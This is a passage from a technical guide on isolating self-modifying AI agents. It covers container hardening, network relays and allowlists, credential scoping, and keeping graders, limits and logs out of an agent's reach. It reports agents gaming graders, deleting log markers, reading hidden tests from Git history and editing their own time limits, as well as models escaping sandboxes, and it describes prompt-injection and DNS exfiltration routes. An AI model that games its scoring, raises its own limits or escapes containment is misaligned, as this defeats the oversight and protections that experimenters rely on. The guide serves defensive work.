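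`--mount` makes one host folder writable, and `--workdir` starts the program there. Docker recommends `--mount` over the older option `-v`. If the given host folder doesn't exist, `-v` creates it, so a spelling mistake produces an empty workspace and no error message. The command does not limit the size of the workspace, so an agent could fill the host's disk. The simplest remedy is to keep the workspace on its own small disk partition.

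Docker connects a container to a network by default. The `--network none` option cuts the container off from every network, but the scaffold then can't reach a model that runs on another company's servers, so most experiments need one filtered connection instead.

The remaining options limit the container's resources. `--memory` allows two gigabytes of memory. `--memory-swap` limits memory and swap space on disk combined, so setting it to the same value as `--memory` prevents the container from using swap. `--cpus` allows the computing time of two processors, and `--pids-limit` allows 128 processes at once. If the container runs out of memory, the kernel ends one of its processes. If it reaches the process limit, it can't start another. Suitable values depend on the agent, since a large test suite may need far more. The command has no time limit because the controller should enforce that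 from outside the container.

The last two lines name the image (the saved files the container starts from) and the program to run. To run the same container under gVisor, the experimenter installs gVisor and adds `--runtime=runsc`. The other options should stay, because gVisor does not make a writable host folder or an open network safer.

*Sandboxing Agent Code* recommends testing the controls before running an agent in the environment. The experimenter tries to read a file on the host, contact a blocked address, and exceed the limits on memory and number of processes, and checks that every attempt fails. They then cancel a run halfway and check that none of its processes are still running. These tests take a few minutes and would reveal, for instance, that the limits were not being enforced in rootless mode.

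### Settings that undo the separation

Three settings remove most of this protection. People usually choose them because they are the quickest way to fix an error message.

Docker's `--privileged` option restores all capabilities, turns off the system-call filter and other default security profiles, and gives the container access to all of the host's devices. Docker warns that such a container is not securely sandboxed and can take control of the host. The option exists for special cases, such as running Docker inside Docker. If an agent needs one extra capability, the experimenter can add only that one.

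A mounted control socket, the file through which commands reach the Docker daemon, is less conspicuous. The daemon normally runs as root, so anyone who can use the socket can have the daemon create a new container with write access to any host folder. The new container need not have the restrictions placed on the agent's own container. Mounting the socket as read-only does not help, because that setting protects the file but does not block commands sent through it. Docker's `--use-api-socket` option also mounts the socket, along with the user's Docker login details.

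Giving a coding agent access to the Docker socket is a tempting mistake in experiments that use SWE-bench, because the benchmark tests each solution in its own container. The controller should start these containers, so that the agent never needs the socket.

The third setting is a writable host folder that contains more than the experiment. Docker can share the host's entire disk without restricting what the container may change. An agent that can write to the user's home folder can damage documents, and it can also run code outside the container by editing the start-up files that the host executes whenever the user opens a command line. The same could happen through a folder shared with a virtual machine.

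Smaller switches each remove one layer of isolation. For example, `--pid=host` shows the container all of the host's processes, and `--security-opt seccomp=unconfined` removes the system-call filter. Instructions for debugging tools often include these switches, so they can easily remain in a script after someone has fixed the problem.

### What four published systems used

| System | Sandbox | Network | Files | Limits |
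|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Isolated sandboxes | Limited | Agents could not modify the host | Strict time and resource limits |
| Hyperagents | Docker containers | No general access to outside networks | Restricted workspace | Time, memory and computing limits |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Isolated containers | None | Host files mounted read-only | 200 task evaluations in each main search |
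| Infinity Machine | Docker containers on the local machine, or rented sandboxes from the cloud company Modal | Off in local containers; on for agents that choose or audit a problem | Read-only system files; controller files and hidden test data absent | About an hour per run, and 4 dollars by default |

These set-ups are much like the command above and differ mainly in network access. In the Infinity Machine, Ganesan gives network access to the agent that searches the literature for an open problem and to the one that audits the resulting task, but not to the agent that later checks the solution. When every job runs in a fresh sandbox, it is easy to give each agent only the access its job requires.

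Agents in *Mendel Gödel Machine* could still read the host files mounted for them. Without network access, an agent could not send what it read to an outside computer, but it could copy the contents into its own code or notes, which people might later publish. Mounting only the folders the agent needs is safer.

The safety sections of the papers on the first three systems don't specify the containers' user accounts, Linux capabilities or system-call filters, so a reader can't tell from them whether the teams hardened their containers or used Docker's defaults. Those sections also don't report any attempt to test the isolation boundary. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues expect safeguards like theirs to come under strain, and perhaps become infeasible, as self-improving systems become more capable.

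### Choosing a boundary for the model

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) reports tests in which capable models could escape misconfigured containers. A model with strong hacking skills also escaped an ordinary virtual machine, according to a report that the security expert Schneier quotes in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026).

The container result mostly supports the case for correct configuration. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports that every success depended on a known misconfiguration or a publicly disclosed flaw, so the tests don't show that a well-configured, fully patched container would fail. The virtual-machine result is more troubling, because many people treat a virtual machine as the safe choice. But it applies to an off-the-shelf machine with more devices than an agent needs, and doesn't show how gVisor or a stripped-down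 virtual machine such as Firecracker would fare. The sensible assumption is that a skilled model has some chance of escaping either one.

A hardened container is reasonable for a model with little skill in computer security, since the main danger is an accident. For a current model that is good at programming, gVisor or a small virtual machine is worth the extra setup, because programming and hacking skills overlap and the model may come across a security flaw while trying to get its tests to pass. A model trained for security work, or modified so that it no longer refuses to carry out attacks, belongs on a separate computer that stores nothing valuable and has no open connection to other machines. Many developers publish security test results with a new model, and these are a better guide to its hacking skill than its general reputation.

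A self-modifying agent's hacking skill can also change during the experiment. The Darwin Gödel Machine got much better at programming while its underlying model stayed the same. Nobody measured whether its hacking skill rose too, but better tools and repeated attempts could plausibly help with both. The boundary should therefore be strong enough to contain the most capable version the search might produce, and researchers should reassess it whenever they connect the scaffold to a newer model.

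Operators can combine boundaries. Researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute ran the containers they tested inside virtual machines, so that a model that escaped its container would still be inside a virtual machine. Two layers help most when they fail for different reasons. A writable folder shared from the host through the virtual machine into the container bypasses both layers.

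### Patches and disposable environments

A known flaw is much easier to exploit than an undiscovered one, so a container on an outdated kernel is less secure than its settings suggest. CVE-2026-31431, a flaw found in 2026 in the kernel's encryption code, could give a program in a container extra privileges. Docker added a block to its default system-call filter, but this does not protect experimenters who run an old version of Docker or have replaced the default filter. The flaw itself remains until the host's kernel is updated.

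A kernel update normally takes effect only after a restart, so an experiment that runs for two weeks without a break will miss any update that appears on the third day. Stopping between generations to restart causes little disruption, because the archive and the scores are already on disk. Users of gVisor or a virtual machine have to update gVisor or the hypervisor as well.

Using a fresh container for each generation, and preferably for each task, removes stray processes, altered settings and half-installed packages. It also makes scores easier to compare because every version starts from the same files. A container image label such as `agent-image:v1` can later point to different contents, but a digest always refers to the same image because it is calculated from the contents. An image that never changes also keeps its old flaws, so operators need to rebuild it periodically and record when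 the experiment switched to the new one.

A harmful routine in the agent's own code can survive the deletion of the container because the next generation inherits that code through the workspace. The controller can limit what passes between generations by copying only the agent's source files and scores into a new workspace and deleting everything else.

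## Network access and credentials

Even if its container has no flaws, an agent can send a private file to a stranger or delete a remote database through a network connection that the experimenter left open. The danger of such a connection depends on the agent's reach, which is the set of computers and services it can contact, and its authority, which is what those services let it do. Authority usually comes from a credential, such as a password, key or token, but some services accept commands from anyone who can contact them.

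### Harm without a break in the container

An agent with full internet access can leak data even if it has no keys, because many websites accept uploads from anyone. The agent in Perot and Chen's demonstration uploaded its screenshot to a public image host this way. Had the screenshot shown unpublished data, the upload would have leaked it. An agent may also follow instructions hidden in the text it reads online, a problem known as prompt injection. In an example from OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a user asks an agent to fix a reported bug, and the bug report contains an instruction to run a script that sends the description of the user's latest code change to an outside server.

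An agent that can reach only the address where its cloud provider accepts commands can still delete backups or start a hundred expensive servers if its key has administrator rights. Network restrictions won't block these commands, because they all go to an approved address. Docker, which sells sandboxes and so has an interest in such stories, describes an outage at Amazon in which an AI agent had the same full access as the engineer who launched it, but without the colleague or review step that would normally have slowed the engineer down.

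A stricter allowlist (the only network destinations a sandbox may contact) would not have protected the cloud account, and removing keys would not have prevented the upload. An experimenter therefore has to limit both what the agent can contact and what its credentials allow it to do.

### Starting with no network

The safest starting point is the `--network none` option in the hardened container command. An offline agent can still edit its code, run tests and read any documentation in the image, but it can't use a key that somebody left in the sandbox.

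Experimenters usually open the network because the agent has to call its model, install packages or read the web. None of these requires a general internet connection.

### Model calls through a relay

An ordinary agent's scaffold can stay outside the sandbox and send in only commands. A self-modifying agent's scaffold is code that no one has read, so it should run inside the sandbox, and it has to contact the model from there. Experimenters can run the model on a machine they control, as Perot and Chen did on a cloud server, but this requires powerful graphics cards and often means using a weaker model.

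The alternative is a relay, a small program outside the sandbox that holds the key and forwards only approved requests. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, describes this arrangement in its guide to deploying agents securely. The container has no network, and the relay runs on the host. The two share a socket, a special file through which programs exchange data. The scaffold sends its request through the socket without the real key. The relay checks the request, adds the key, sends it to the model provider and passes back the reply. In the hardened command, this takes two extra lines:

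```
  --mount type=bind,src=/run/model-relay,dst=/run/model-relay,readonly \
  --env MODEL_API_KEY=placeholder \
```

The placeholder is needed because many programs won't start without a key. The mounted folder should contain only the socket. Its read-only setting prevents the agent from replacing the socket. If the scaffold can only contact a network address, a small forwarding program inside the container can pass its requests to the socket. gVisor blocks connections to host sockets by default, so its users have to enable them.

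A relay should accept very few kinds of request, unlike Docker's control socket. OpenAI's *codex-responses-api-proxy* forwards requests for a model response and rejects all others. A firewall that permits all connections to the provider would give the agent access to every service there, including file storage, and would let it use another customer's key to upload files to that customer's account. A relay that always inserts the experimenter's key prevents such uploads.

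Restricting the type of request still leaves a gap, because some providers will search the web or contact outside tools from their own servers if a request includes those options. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* explains that these remote tools connect from OpenAI's service, so a firewall around the sandbox has no effect on them. The relay therefore has to inspect each request and block these options. It can also limit which models the agent may use and how much it may spend.

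Without a relay, the key usually sits in the sandbox. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* states that the Docker sandbox for the company's own Hermes agent normally holds the user's real keys, which a misled agent could read and send elsewhere. To prevent this, the company uses an open-source relay that replaces a placeholder with the real key.

The relay should run under a different user account from the agent, so that the agent can't read the key from the relay's memory. A reply can also reveal the key, for instance if an error message repeats the request. Docker's relay can search replies for certain keys it has inserted and mask them, even in several common encodings, but Docker's *Manage credentials* warns that the search will miss some, such as a key split across two fields.

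### Packages without a live connection

Most coding agents need the same few dozen packages throughout an experiment. The experimenter can install them while building the container image and then start the agent offline. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works similarly in the cloud. Its setup stage can use the network. According to OpenAI, any secrets the user has supplied are available only during setup, and the agent then works offline unless the user allows network access.

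A self-modifying agent could undermine this arrangement by editing the package list or the setup script. If the next generation's setup then runs with the network on, code that the agent wrote and nobody has read will have access to the internet and perhaps to the secrets. The setup files should therefore stay outside the workspace, and a person should approve any additions.

If agents need a wider choice of packages, the experimenter can offer a read-only mirror, a local copy of selected packages that agents can download from but not upload to. For Python, the mirror can simply be a mounted folder of package files, and `pip install --no-index --find-links /packages` installs from it without contacting the internet. A mirror that fetches missing packages from the public internet on request is less safe, because it sends names chosen by the agent to an outside server and brings back code that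 nobody has selected.

### Reading the web in a separate phase

Some experiments need current information, such as the best published solution to a problem. A separate agent can collect it in its own sandbox, and the controller can then copy the result into the offline sandbox.

In the autonomous mode of the Infinity Machine, only the scout and auditor agents have network access. The scout writes down its chosen problem, the current record and a program to check solutions. The controller tests that program in a sandbox without a network, using at least four cases with known answers. The auditor then looks for errors in the task and checks whether the record is current. In the first of three autonomous runs, the auditor rejected a task because its record was out of date. Ganesan believes the system would otherwise have reported a false discovery.

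The sandbox used for reading the web should hold no private data or keys, and information should flow only from the web to the main agent. If an evolved agent does the reading, its code and notes are also in the sandbox and could leak private data. A fixed reading agent that receives only a question avoids most of this risk, as long as the question contains nothing private.

Copied web pages can still contain hidden instructions. These might lead the offline agent to write bad code, but they cannot make it send anything to an outside server. They could also end up in its memory and affect later generations, so the controller should keep a record of which pages the agent was given.

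Starting a new sandbox for each phase is better than switching one sandbox's network on and off. The cloud company Vercel lets customers change a sandbox's network rules without restarting the program inside. But a program that the agent started offline would then keep running when the connection opened, with access to whatever the offline sandbox contained.

### How an allowlist works

If the agent needs a live connection, an allowlist can limit what it connects to. A firewall can enforce the list by IP address for every program in the container, whatever the program's settings. However, large services change their addresses often, and thousands of unrelated websites may share one address. Vercel's documentation notes that a rule based on address ranges therefore can't also enforce rules about individual sites.

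Filtering by site name is easier to maintain than filtering by address. Before a program connects to a website, it looks up the site's name to get a numerical address. A filter can answer these lookups for approved names and report that all other names don't exist. A program that already has an address can skip the lookup, so OpenSandbox, a system for running agents in containers, can add a firewall that allows connections only to addresses the filter has returned for approved names.

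DNS lookups also need to be controlled because they send messages outside the container. A lookup for a name that isn't cached normally goes to a server run by the domain's owner. Since a name can be up to 253 characters long, a program could leak a long document by encoding it in the names of a few thousand lookups, even if every other connection is blocked. Vercel's strictest setting blocks DNS lookups along with all other traffic.

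The most precise method is to send all traffic through a proxy, a program that makes connections for the sandbox. The relay for model calls is a specialised proxy. A proxy that decrypts traffic can distinguish between reading a page and uploading a file, but programs in the sandbox have to trust its security certificate. A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic has to rely on the site name the program gives. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to give an approved name and reach a different site.

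Telling programs to use a proxy is also not enough, because some ignore the instruction. The standard function for web requests in Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, ignores it by default. The proxy therefore has to be the only way out of the container. In Docker's sandbox product, all ordinary web traffic has to pass through a proxy on the host. According to Docker's *Local policy*, the user can permit other connections by address and port, but the product always blocks UDP, which many video calls use, and ICMP, which the "ping" test uses.

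OpenAI also offers an option to block all web requests except those meant for reading. This prevents ordinary uploads and keeps an agent from accidentally posting a comment. But the agent still writes the web address in a read request, and that address can carry data, just as a lookup can.

### Ready-made lists and local addresses

Ready-made allowlists save time but are often much too broad for a self-modifying agent. OpenAI's list of common programming sites has about 70 domains, including github.com, google.com and azure.com. Docker's middle setting, Balanced, permits every address ending in `blob.core.windows.net`, where Microsoft's cloud customers store files. Anyone can become a customer, so the rule also covers strangers' storage. An experimenter should start with an empty list and add a site only when a run fails without it.

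The list must also exclude the local network. Printers, home storage devices and test databases often accept commands from any computer on the same network without a password, so an agent that can reach them can control them. The usual private address ranges are `10.0.0.0/8`, `172.16.0.0/12` and `192.168.0.0/16`. The range `127.0.0.0/8` refers to the computer itself, and a badly configured proxy can let an agent use it to reach services on the host.

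On a rented cloud server, the most important address to block is `169.254.169.254`. It belongs to the metadata service, which gives programs information about the server they run on and often provides temporary keys to the owner's cloud account. An agent that starts without keys could obtain one with a single request. The documentation for isorun, a small sandbox provider, uses this address as an example of one to block. Giving the server no cloud permissions is also wise, because the metadata service then has no keys to provide.

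These checks should apply to the numerical address a lookup returns, because a harmless-looking name can point to a local address. According to Docker, an earlier version of its sandbox checked addresses this way and so caught alternative names for the host. Rules for IPv6, the newer address format, need the same exclusions.

Buyers can learn little about a product's network restrictions from the word "sandbox." Google's Agent Sandbox blocks local networks and the metadata service by default but leaves the public internet open, according to Aident's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation*, a company blog post. Experimenters should test the rules from inside the sandbox, after removing any real keys, and use servers they own as targets. They should also log blocked requests, since firewall alerts were the first sign of trouble in the ROME case.

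### Every permitted service is part of the boundary

A permitted service extends the agent's reach to whatever that service can contact. An agent might use the service's ordinary features in an unexpected way or exploit a flaw. OpenAI reports that in July 2026, during internal security tests, its models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The test environment had no direct internet access, but it could contact supporting services.

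OpenAI's models were unusually skilled at hacking, and the tests ran without some of the safeguards in its public products. Most experimenters will face less risk, but their networks often have the same structure. GitLab (2026), a company that hosts software projects, points out that the risk applies to any system that runs code and limits its connections to a list of permitted destinations.

After the incident, OpenAI restricted outbound connections to a short list of destinations and barred high-risk experiments from direct or indirect internet access. Those that need web content must get stored copies from a separate service. OpenAI also added a second, independent set of network controls outside the sandbox and is isolating or replacing the supporting services.

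On a smaller scale, an experimenter can run the relay and any mirror in separate containers, keep them patched, and give each one only the connections it needs. The relay needs to reach the model provider but not the home network. Mounting a folder of packages instead of running a package server leaves one fewer program to exploit.

### Limiting what a credential can do

A relay lets an agent use a key without seeing it. Docker's sandboxes can handle a login key for code-hosting sites in the same way. The agent can't read or copy the key, but it can ask the host to sign in with it. This stops the agent from sharing the key or using it after the run, but during the run the agent can still do nearly anything the key's owner can do on those sites.

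An account used only for the experiment, with its own budget and no other projects in it, limits the damage the agent can do. OpenAI recommends a dedicated project for each application, and most cloud providers offer something similar.

The key should permit only the actions the task requires. A key that can read one folder of data is much safer than one that can manage the whole account. For agents that run in customers' own sandboxes, OpenAI issues a key that can only connect the sandbox to OpenAI's service. Code written by the agent can read this key, so OpenAI tells customers to keep their more powerful application key outside the sandbox.

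Short-lived keys limit how long a leaked key can be used. A key that expires after an hour won't last through a two-week experiment, but the relay can renew it without involving the agent. Docker's relay can fetch keys from a password manager by running a command on the host. Docker warns users to keep that command, and any files it loads, outside folders that the sandbox can change. Otherwise, an agent could edit a script that the host then runs with access to the keys.

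Default settings can widen an agent's access without the user noticing. Docker's product makes a stored key available to every sandbox unless the user assigns it to one. In simpler sandboxes that run programs directly on the host, the agent may inherit keys from the command line that launched it. The launch script in Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* removes settings with names that look like key names, but it would not remove a key stored in a project file.

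Before the run starts, the experimenter should know how to revoke every key through the service that issued it. If the experimenter suspects misuse, revoking the key is more reliable than deleting it from the sandbox, since a copy may exist elsewhere. Revocation doesn't undo what the agent has already done, so the experimenter also has to look for servers the agent started or keys it created.

A decoy key can reveal misuse because it looks like a real credential but gives access to nothing, and any attempt to use it raises an alarm. OpenAI is adding what it calls "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems, though its report doesn't describe them. In an offline sandbox, the relay can search requests for the decoy, and the controller can search the agent's code and notes. Giving each generation a different decoy would show which version first copied it.

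Operators need to interpret any alarm from a decoy credential, because an agent might set it off by printing all its settings while looking for a bug. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence of good behaviour, since the agent may have recognised the decoy or never come across it. Decoys can therefore supplement the other limits but not replace them.

### What each opening buys and costs

An obvious objection is that an offline agent is less useful. This is often true, but the loss depends on which connection is missing.

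| Opening | What it buys | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls through a relay | A strong model without expensive hardware | The provider receives everything in the agent's requests, and charges for them |
| Packages from an image or a fixed mirror | The usual programming tools | The agent can't try a package that nobody selected |
| Live access to public package sites | Any package at any time | Unread outside code comes in, and data can leave |
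| Web reading in a separate phase | Current facts and documentation | Delay, and the risk of hidden instructions in the text |
| Open web access during the task | Immediate answers to new questions | Data can leave for any site, and the agent may find the test answers online |
| A key to a cloud or code-hosting account | The agent can publish or deploy its own work | Mistakes affect real systems, sometimes permanently |

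Open web access can also spoil the experiment. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects whose developers have already published the solutions, so an agent that can search the web may raise its score by finding a solution instead of getting better at programming.

The Infinity Machine is encouraging evidence that agents can do useful work offline. Ganesan reports that it improved on the published records for four open problems in quantum information, and its problem-solving agents had no network access by default. But he had chosen problems that seemed suited to this kind of search, checked them against the literature himself, and written the agents' notes. Keeping the agents offline meant that a person had to do some of the reading. For a short experiment, this may take a few hours. If it would take longer, a separate web phase is better than giving the main agent an open connection.

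## Keeping the scoring, the limits and the logs out of the agent's reach

A container with no network can keep the host safe, but an agent inside it can still make the experiment worthless by changing how it is scored. Suppose the scoring script sits in the agent's workspace, and an edit makes it skip most of the tests that fail. The new version appears to solve 95% of its tasks, although it is no better than its parent, which solved 20%. The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents at random, with weights that favor higher scores. If neither version has children yet, one that scores 95% is about 21 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 20%. The search would therefore spend most of its remaining rounds on descendants of the version that broke the script.

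Safeguards also fail if the agent can change them. A time limit stored in a file that the agent can edit holds only until some version of the agent changes it. If the agent can rewrite its log, nobody can use the log to find out what the agent did.

### What the agent may edit

Ganesan's rule for the Infinity Machine is that the agent may edit anything it could have a legitimate reason to change, except what would let it change its own grade. The same rule works for the agent's limits and logs.

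| Part of the system | Who may change it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, prompts, memory, the procedure for proposing edits | The agent | These are what the experiment is meant to improve |
| Practice tests | The agent, in its own copy | It needs feedback while it works |
| The grader and the hidden tests | People only | A change could raise the score without any improvement |
| Time and spending limits | People only | A limit that the agent can raise is optional |
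| The archive and the logs | The controller, which only adds to them | People need them to undo changes and trace mistakes |
| The choice of parents | Usually people only | An agent could favour its own descendants whatever their scores |

The last row is open to debate. Zhang and colleagues think that fixing parent selection and scoring, as in the main Hyperagents experiments, makes the system safer and more stable but limits how far it can improve itself. Ganesan ran into that limit when the controller's original instructions, which told his agents which search strategy to try, did poorly on mathematics. He rewrote them by hand, and the next session on the same problem produced a new result. He now wants the system to propose its own strategies, subject to the same checks as any other edit.

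Leaving the grader out of the agent's sandbox is better than mounting it as read-only, because an agent that can read the grader can look for its weak points.

### Markers removed from a log

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to use the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce hallucinated tool use, in which a model claims to have used a tool it didn't use and may make up the output. The scoring function detected these cases from markers in the agent's log. One version of the agent removed the markers, despite instructions not to. The scoring function then detected no hallucinations and gave that version a high score, although it still had the problem.

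The markers were part of the grader, but they came from code that the agent could edit, and only an instruction protected them. The Infinity Machine's controller records tool calls itself and ignores the agent's account of what it ran.

### A separate sandbox for the grader

An agent in the Infinity Machine works in a sandbox that holds the problem statement, some notes and a practice grader. When the agent finishes, the controller runs the real grader on its solution in a fresh sandbox, so the score is unaffected if the agent altered the Python installation in the first sandbox or left a program running there.

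Where a task allows it, the controller scores each solution on both public and hidden data, but agents see only the public scores. At the end of a session, the controller picks the solution with the best public score, and Ganesan reports that solution's hidden score. The controller doesn't pick by hidden score because the search would then gradually fit the hidden data too.

In a chip-design task, the agents had to cut the energy a circuit uses for each multiplication. The original design used 578.9 femtojoules. The best new design used 128.8 on the public workload and 130.1 on the hidden one, which showed that the agents had not merely tuned the circuit to the data they could see. Other tasks have no hidden data because a program can check any answer completely. Their hidden score comes from running the same grader again, which adds no protection if the grader's rules are wrong.

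A separate sandbox doesn't help if the grader loads the agent's solution into its own process, as many test programs do. The solution's code can then read the expected answers from memory or end the program early with an exit code that means success. A safer grader runs the solution as a separate program under another user account, sends it the inputs, and compares the outputs with answers that the solution can't read.

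### Answers in the version history

Hidden tests can also reach the agent by accident. The Hyperagents set-up for Polyglot-style tasks gave each agent a Git project reset to an early state, with an unfinished program and its documentation. The hidden tests and the model solution were no longer among the current files, but Git stores every saved state of a project, and ordinary Git commands could retrieve them from a later one.

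Roesner and Kohno (2026) found this leak while preparing security experiments on self-modifying agents for *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*. In some preliminary runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered the tests and the solution from the Git history and used them. The Darwin Gödel Machine had the same flaw. Roesner and Kohno fixed both systems by removing the history from the agent's container, and the Hyperagents developers confirmed the problem and the fix.

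The published Polyglot scores may still be sound, because those experiments used older models that may never have looked in the history. But a leak that one model ignores can spoil the results as soon as the experimenter switches to a better one. Removing the history takes four commands, which the controller should run before the agent's container starts:

```
rm -rf task/.git
git -C task init
git -C task add --all
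git -C task commit -m "Starting files"
```

The first command deletes the old history, and the others start a new one, so the agent can still use Git for its own work. The experimenter can then search the finished container for a distinctive line from the model solution, since a copy may also survive in package folders or temporary files.

### Accepting or rejecting a new version

When the Infinity Machine proposes a change to itself, the controller rejects any edit that touches protected files. It then runs the new version and the current one on two sets of small programming tasks. The agent may learn from results on the first set, which includes reading a data format and planning a round trip. The second set, which includes packing items into bins, is held out.

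The controller rejects the new version if its score on either set falls by more than 0.03, or if it costs more than 1.5 times as much to run as the current version. The 0.03 margin, called the noise band, allows for the fact that the same agent can score slightly differently from one run to the next. A gain of more than 0.3 has to wait for human review. The table applies these rules to four invented versions, each compared with a current version that scores 0.60 on both sets and costs $1.00 to run.

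| Version | First set | Held-out set | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0.58 | 1.20 dollars | Accept, since the loss of 0.02 is within the noise band |
| B | 0.70 | 0.56 | 1.00 dollar | Reject, since the held-out score fell by 0.04 |
| C | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.60 dollars | Reject, since it costs too much |
| D | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.00 dollar | Hold for review, since both gains exceed 0.3 |

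Two of these thresholds have weaknesses. The cost ceiling is relative to the current version, so the cost could grow by a factor of 1.5 with each accepted version and reach about five times the original after four. An absolute ceiling prevents this. The review threshold is useless when scores are already high. The real starting version scored 0.927 and 1.000 on a scale that ends at 1, so no successor could have gained 0.3 on either set. Harder tasks would leave room for a gain that large.

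The gate has also had very little use. Ganesan reports putting only one self-derived version through it, the one with four lines of self-written advice, and the controller rejected that version on cost. Its small gain on the first set was within the noise band, and each task ran only once. The original version of the agent produced all the research results in the paper, and Ganesan concludes that he has no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems.

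Rolling back a bad version works only because the controller keeps the old versions where the agent can't edit them. Scores need separate attention because restoring old code doesn't correct a result that a faulty grader has recorded.

### Four gamed scores

The Infinity Machine's agents exploited faulty graders four times, usually within one round of a search. They found answers that the graders' rules rewarded by mistake, and did not alter the graders. The agents were working on research problems rather than editing themselves, so the gate for new versions was not involved.

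The first task was to build a neural network that could add two ten-digit numbers with as few parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) as possible. One session produced a network with five parameters. In the next session, agents took two and a half minutes to cut the count to one by writing the other four numbers into the program as fixed constants, which the grader didn't count. Under a stricter grader, the count went back to five.

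The second task was to find a quantum error-correcting code larger than the best known one, which had size 24. To encourage progress, the grader gave partial credit for a candidate of size 25 that wasn't quite a valid code. It measured the error *r*, which has to be almost zero in a valid code, and for errors between one in a billion and 1 it gave the candidate a value of

24 + 0.999 × (−log₁₀ *r*) / 9

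An agent submitted a candidate that had an error of 0.072 and was useless as a code. The original scoring formula gives it 24.13, slightly more than the 24 for a real code of size 24. Ganesan changed the formula so that partial credit starts only when the error is below 0.01. A rule that flags large jumps would have missed this case, because the false candidate scored 0.8127 on the grader's final scale and the real code scored 0.80.

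The other two incidents came from a search for unknown planets in measurements by NASA's TESS space telescope. A planet that passes in front of its star causes a small dip in the star's light. Agents mistook glitches in the data for dips of 500% to 1,200%, but a planet can't block more than 100% of a star's light. After a correction, another agent noticed that the grader limited the credit for some kinds of finding but not for dips seen only once or twice, and submitted 279 of those.

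Hidden data did not prevent the first planet incident. When Ganesan rescored the same list of claims with corrected rules, the public score fell from 94.5 to 30.5 and the hidden score from 77.5 to 21.75. Hidden data reveals when an agent has fitted its answer to the public examples, but it can't reveal a scoring rule that rewards the wrong thing on both sets.

Ganesan had more success after testing the grader on real planets and made-up ones. The final planet grader accepted 47 of 60 known planet candidates from one list and 30 of 49 known planets from another, and rejected all 80 random fakes. A grader this strict would also reject many real discoveries. An agent seeking high scores will produce more convincing fakes than a random generator, so rejecting every random fake is only a minimum requirement for a grader.

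Of the 104 recorded runs in the main experiments, 39 appeared to improve on the solution they started from. In eight of these, some or all of the gain came from a faulty grader. The agent gamed the grader outright in three, and the other five were planet searches scored by rules that turned out to be exploitable. So about a fifth of the apparent improvements were doubtful, even though the system's designer had kept the graders out of the agents' reach from the start.

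### A score that ran backwards

A grader can also be wrong without anyone exploiting it. In one autonomous run, an agent chose to build a smaller sorting network for 31 inputs. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps that each compare two values and swap them if necessary, and the best known one for 31 inputs has 180 steps. The agent that wrote the task also set the scoring range and entered its two ends in the wrong order, so networks with more steps scored higher.

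| Steps in the network | Intended score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 186 (an older design) | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 180 (the record) | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| 179 (would be a new record) | 0.636 | 0.364 |

The controller had checked that the grader accepted valid networks and rejected invalid ones, but not that better networks scored higher. A second agent audited the task and assumed that they did. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that the auditor had given the record as 0.545, which didn't match the recorded 0.4545, but did not find out why.

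The mistake did no damage, because no agent found a valid network with 179 steps. One agent came close, with a 179-step network that failed on one input pattern. If that network had worked, the system would have treated it as a regression and left it out of the report.

The controller could have caught the error with its existing test cases. These included valid networks with 180, 181 and 186 steps, so it only had to check that their scores came out in that order. Ganesan, who had made the same mistake on the chip task and caught it before any agent ran, recommends adding this check. It takes one line of code and works for any grader that produces a number.

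### Time limits

The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI released in 2024 to automate machine-learning research, is a well-known early case of an agent editing its own limit. When its experiments ran past the time allowed, it sometimes tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. It could do this without escaping from anything because the limit was in code it could edit. In another run, its code kept starting new copies of itself.

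The controller should therefore measure the time on the host and stop the whole container when the time is up. To do this with the hardened command for running a container, the experimenter replaces `--rm` with `--detach --name gen-042`, which starts the container in the background under a name. The controller then runs:

```
timeout 3600 docker wait gen-042 || docker kill gen-042
docker logs gen-042 > logs/gen-042.txt 2>&1
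docker rm gen-042
```

The first line waits up to an hour for the agent to finish. If the agent is still running then, it stops the container and any programs the agent left running in the background. The other lines save what the agent printed and delete the container. Setting the time limit on `docker run` itself is less reliable, because stopping that command can leave the container running.

A limit also stops being enforced if its controller stops while the container keeps running. A controller can stop when the command-line window it was started from closes. Ganesan lost one run this way, and his sessions now run as background services, which keep running after a window closes.

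Agents should save their best result as they go. In one early session, an agent found a new record but ran out of memory before saving anything, and another agent lost its work when it reached its step limit. After losses like these, people are tempted to raise the limits, but regular saving would solve the problem.

### Spending limits

The $7.15 run exceeded Ganesan's session budget because the budget only stopped new runs from starting, so a run already under way could keep spending. The controller now checks each run's spending against its cap, normally $4, before every call to the model.

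A run can still exceed this kind of cap by the cost of its last call. One run had cost $4.15 when the $4 cap stopped it. A session can exceed its budget by more. If two agents working in parallel both start just before a $10 session budget runs out, the session could cost about $18.

A spending cap is harder to enforce on a self-modifying agent, because a new version of the scaffold might send 50 requests at once. If the program that enforces the cap checks only what the agent has already spent, all 50 pass before the first charge is recorded. The relay that forwards model calls can prevent this by reserving the maximum price of each call before sending it, then releasing the unspent part afterwards. The maximum is known if the relay also limits the length of the reply.

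Rented hardware needs its own spending limit. In a task that trained small language models, the graphics cards cost at least 25 dollars, while the calls to Claude cost less than 10. The cloud provider's spending limit eventually stopped the session, and four runs ended without a valid result. This was inconvenient, but a limit set with the provider works even if the experimenter's own controller has a bug.

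### Logs that nobody can rewrite

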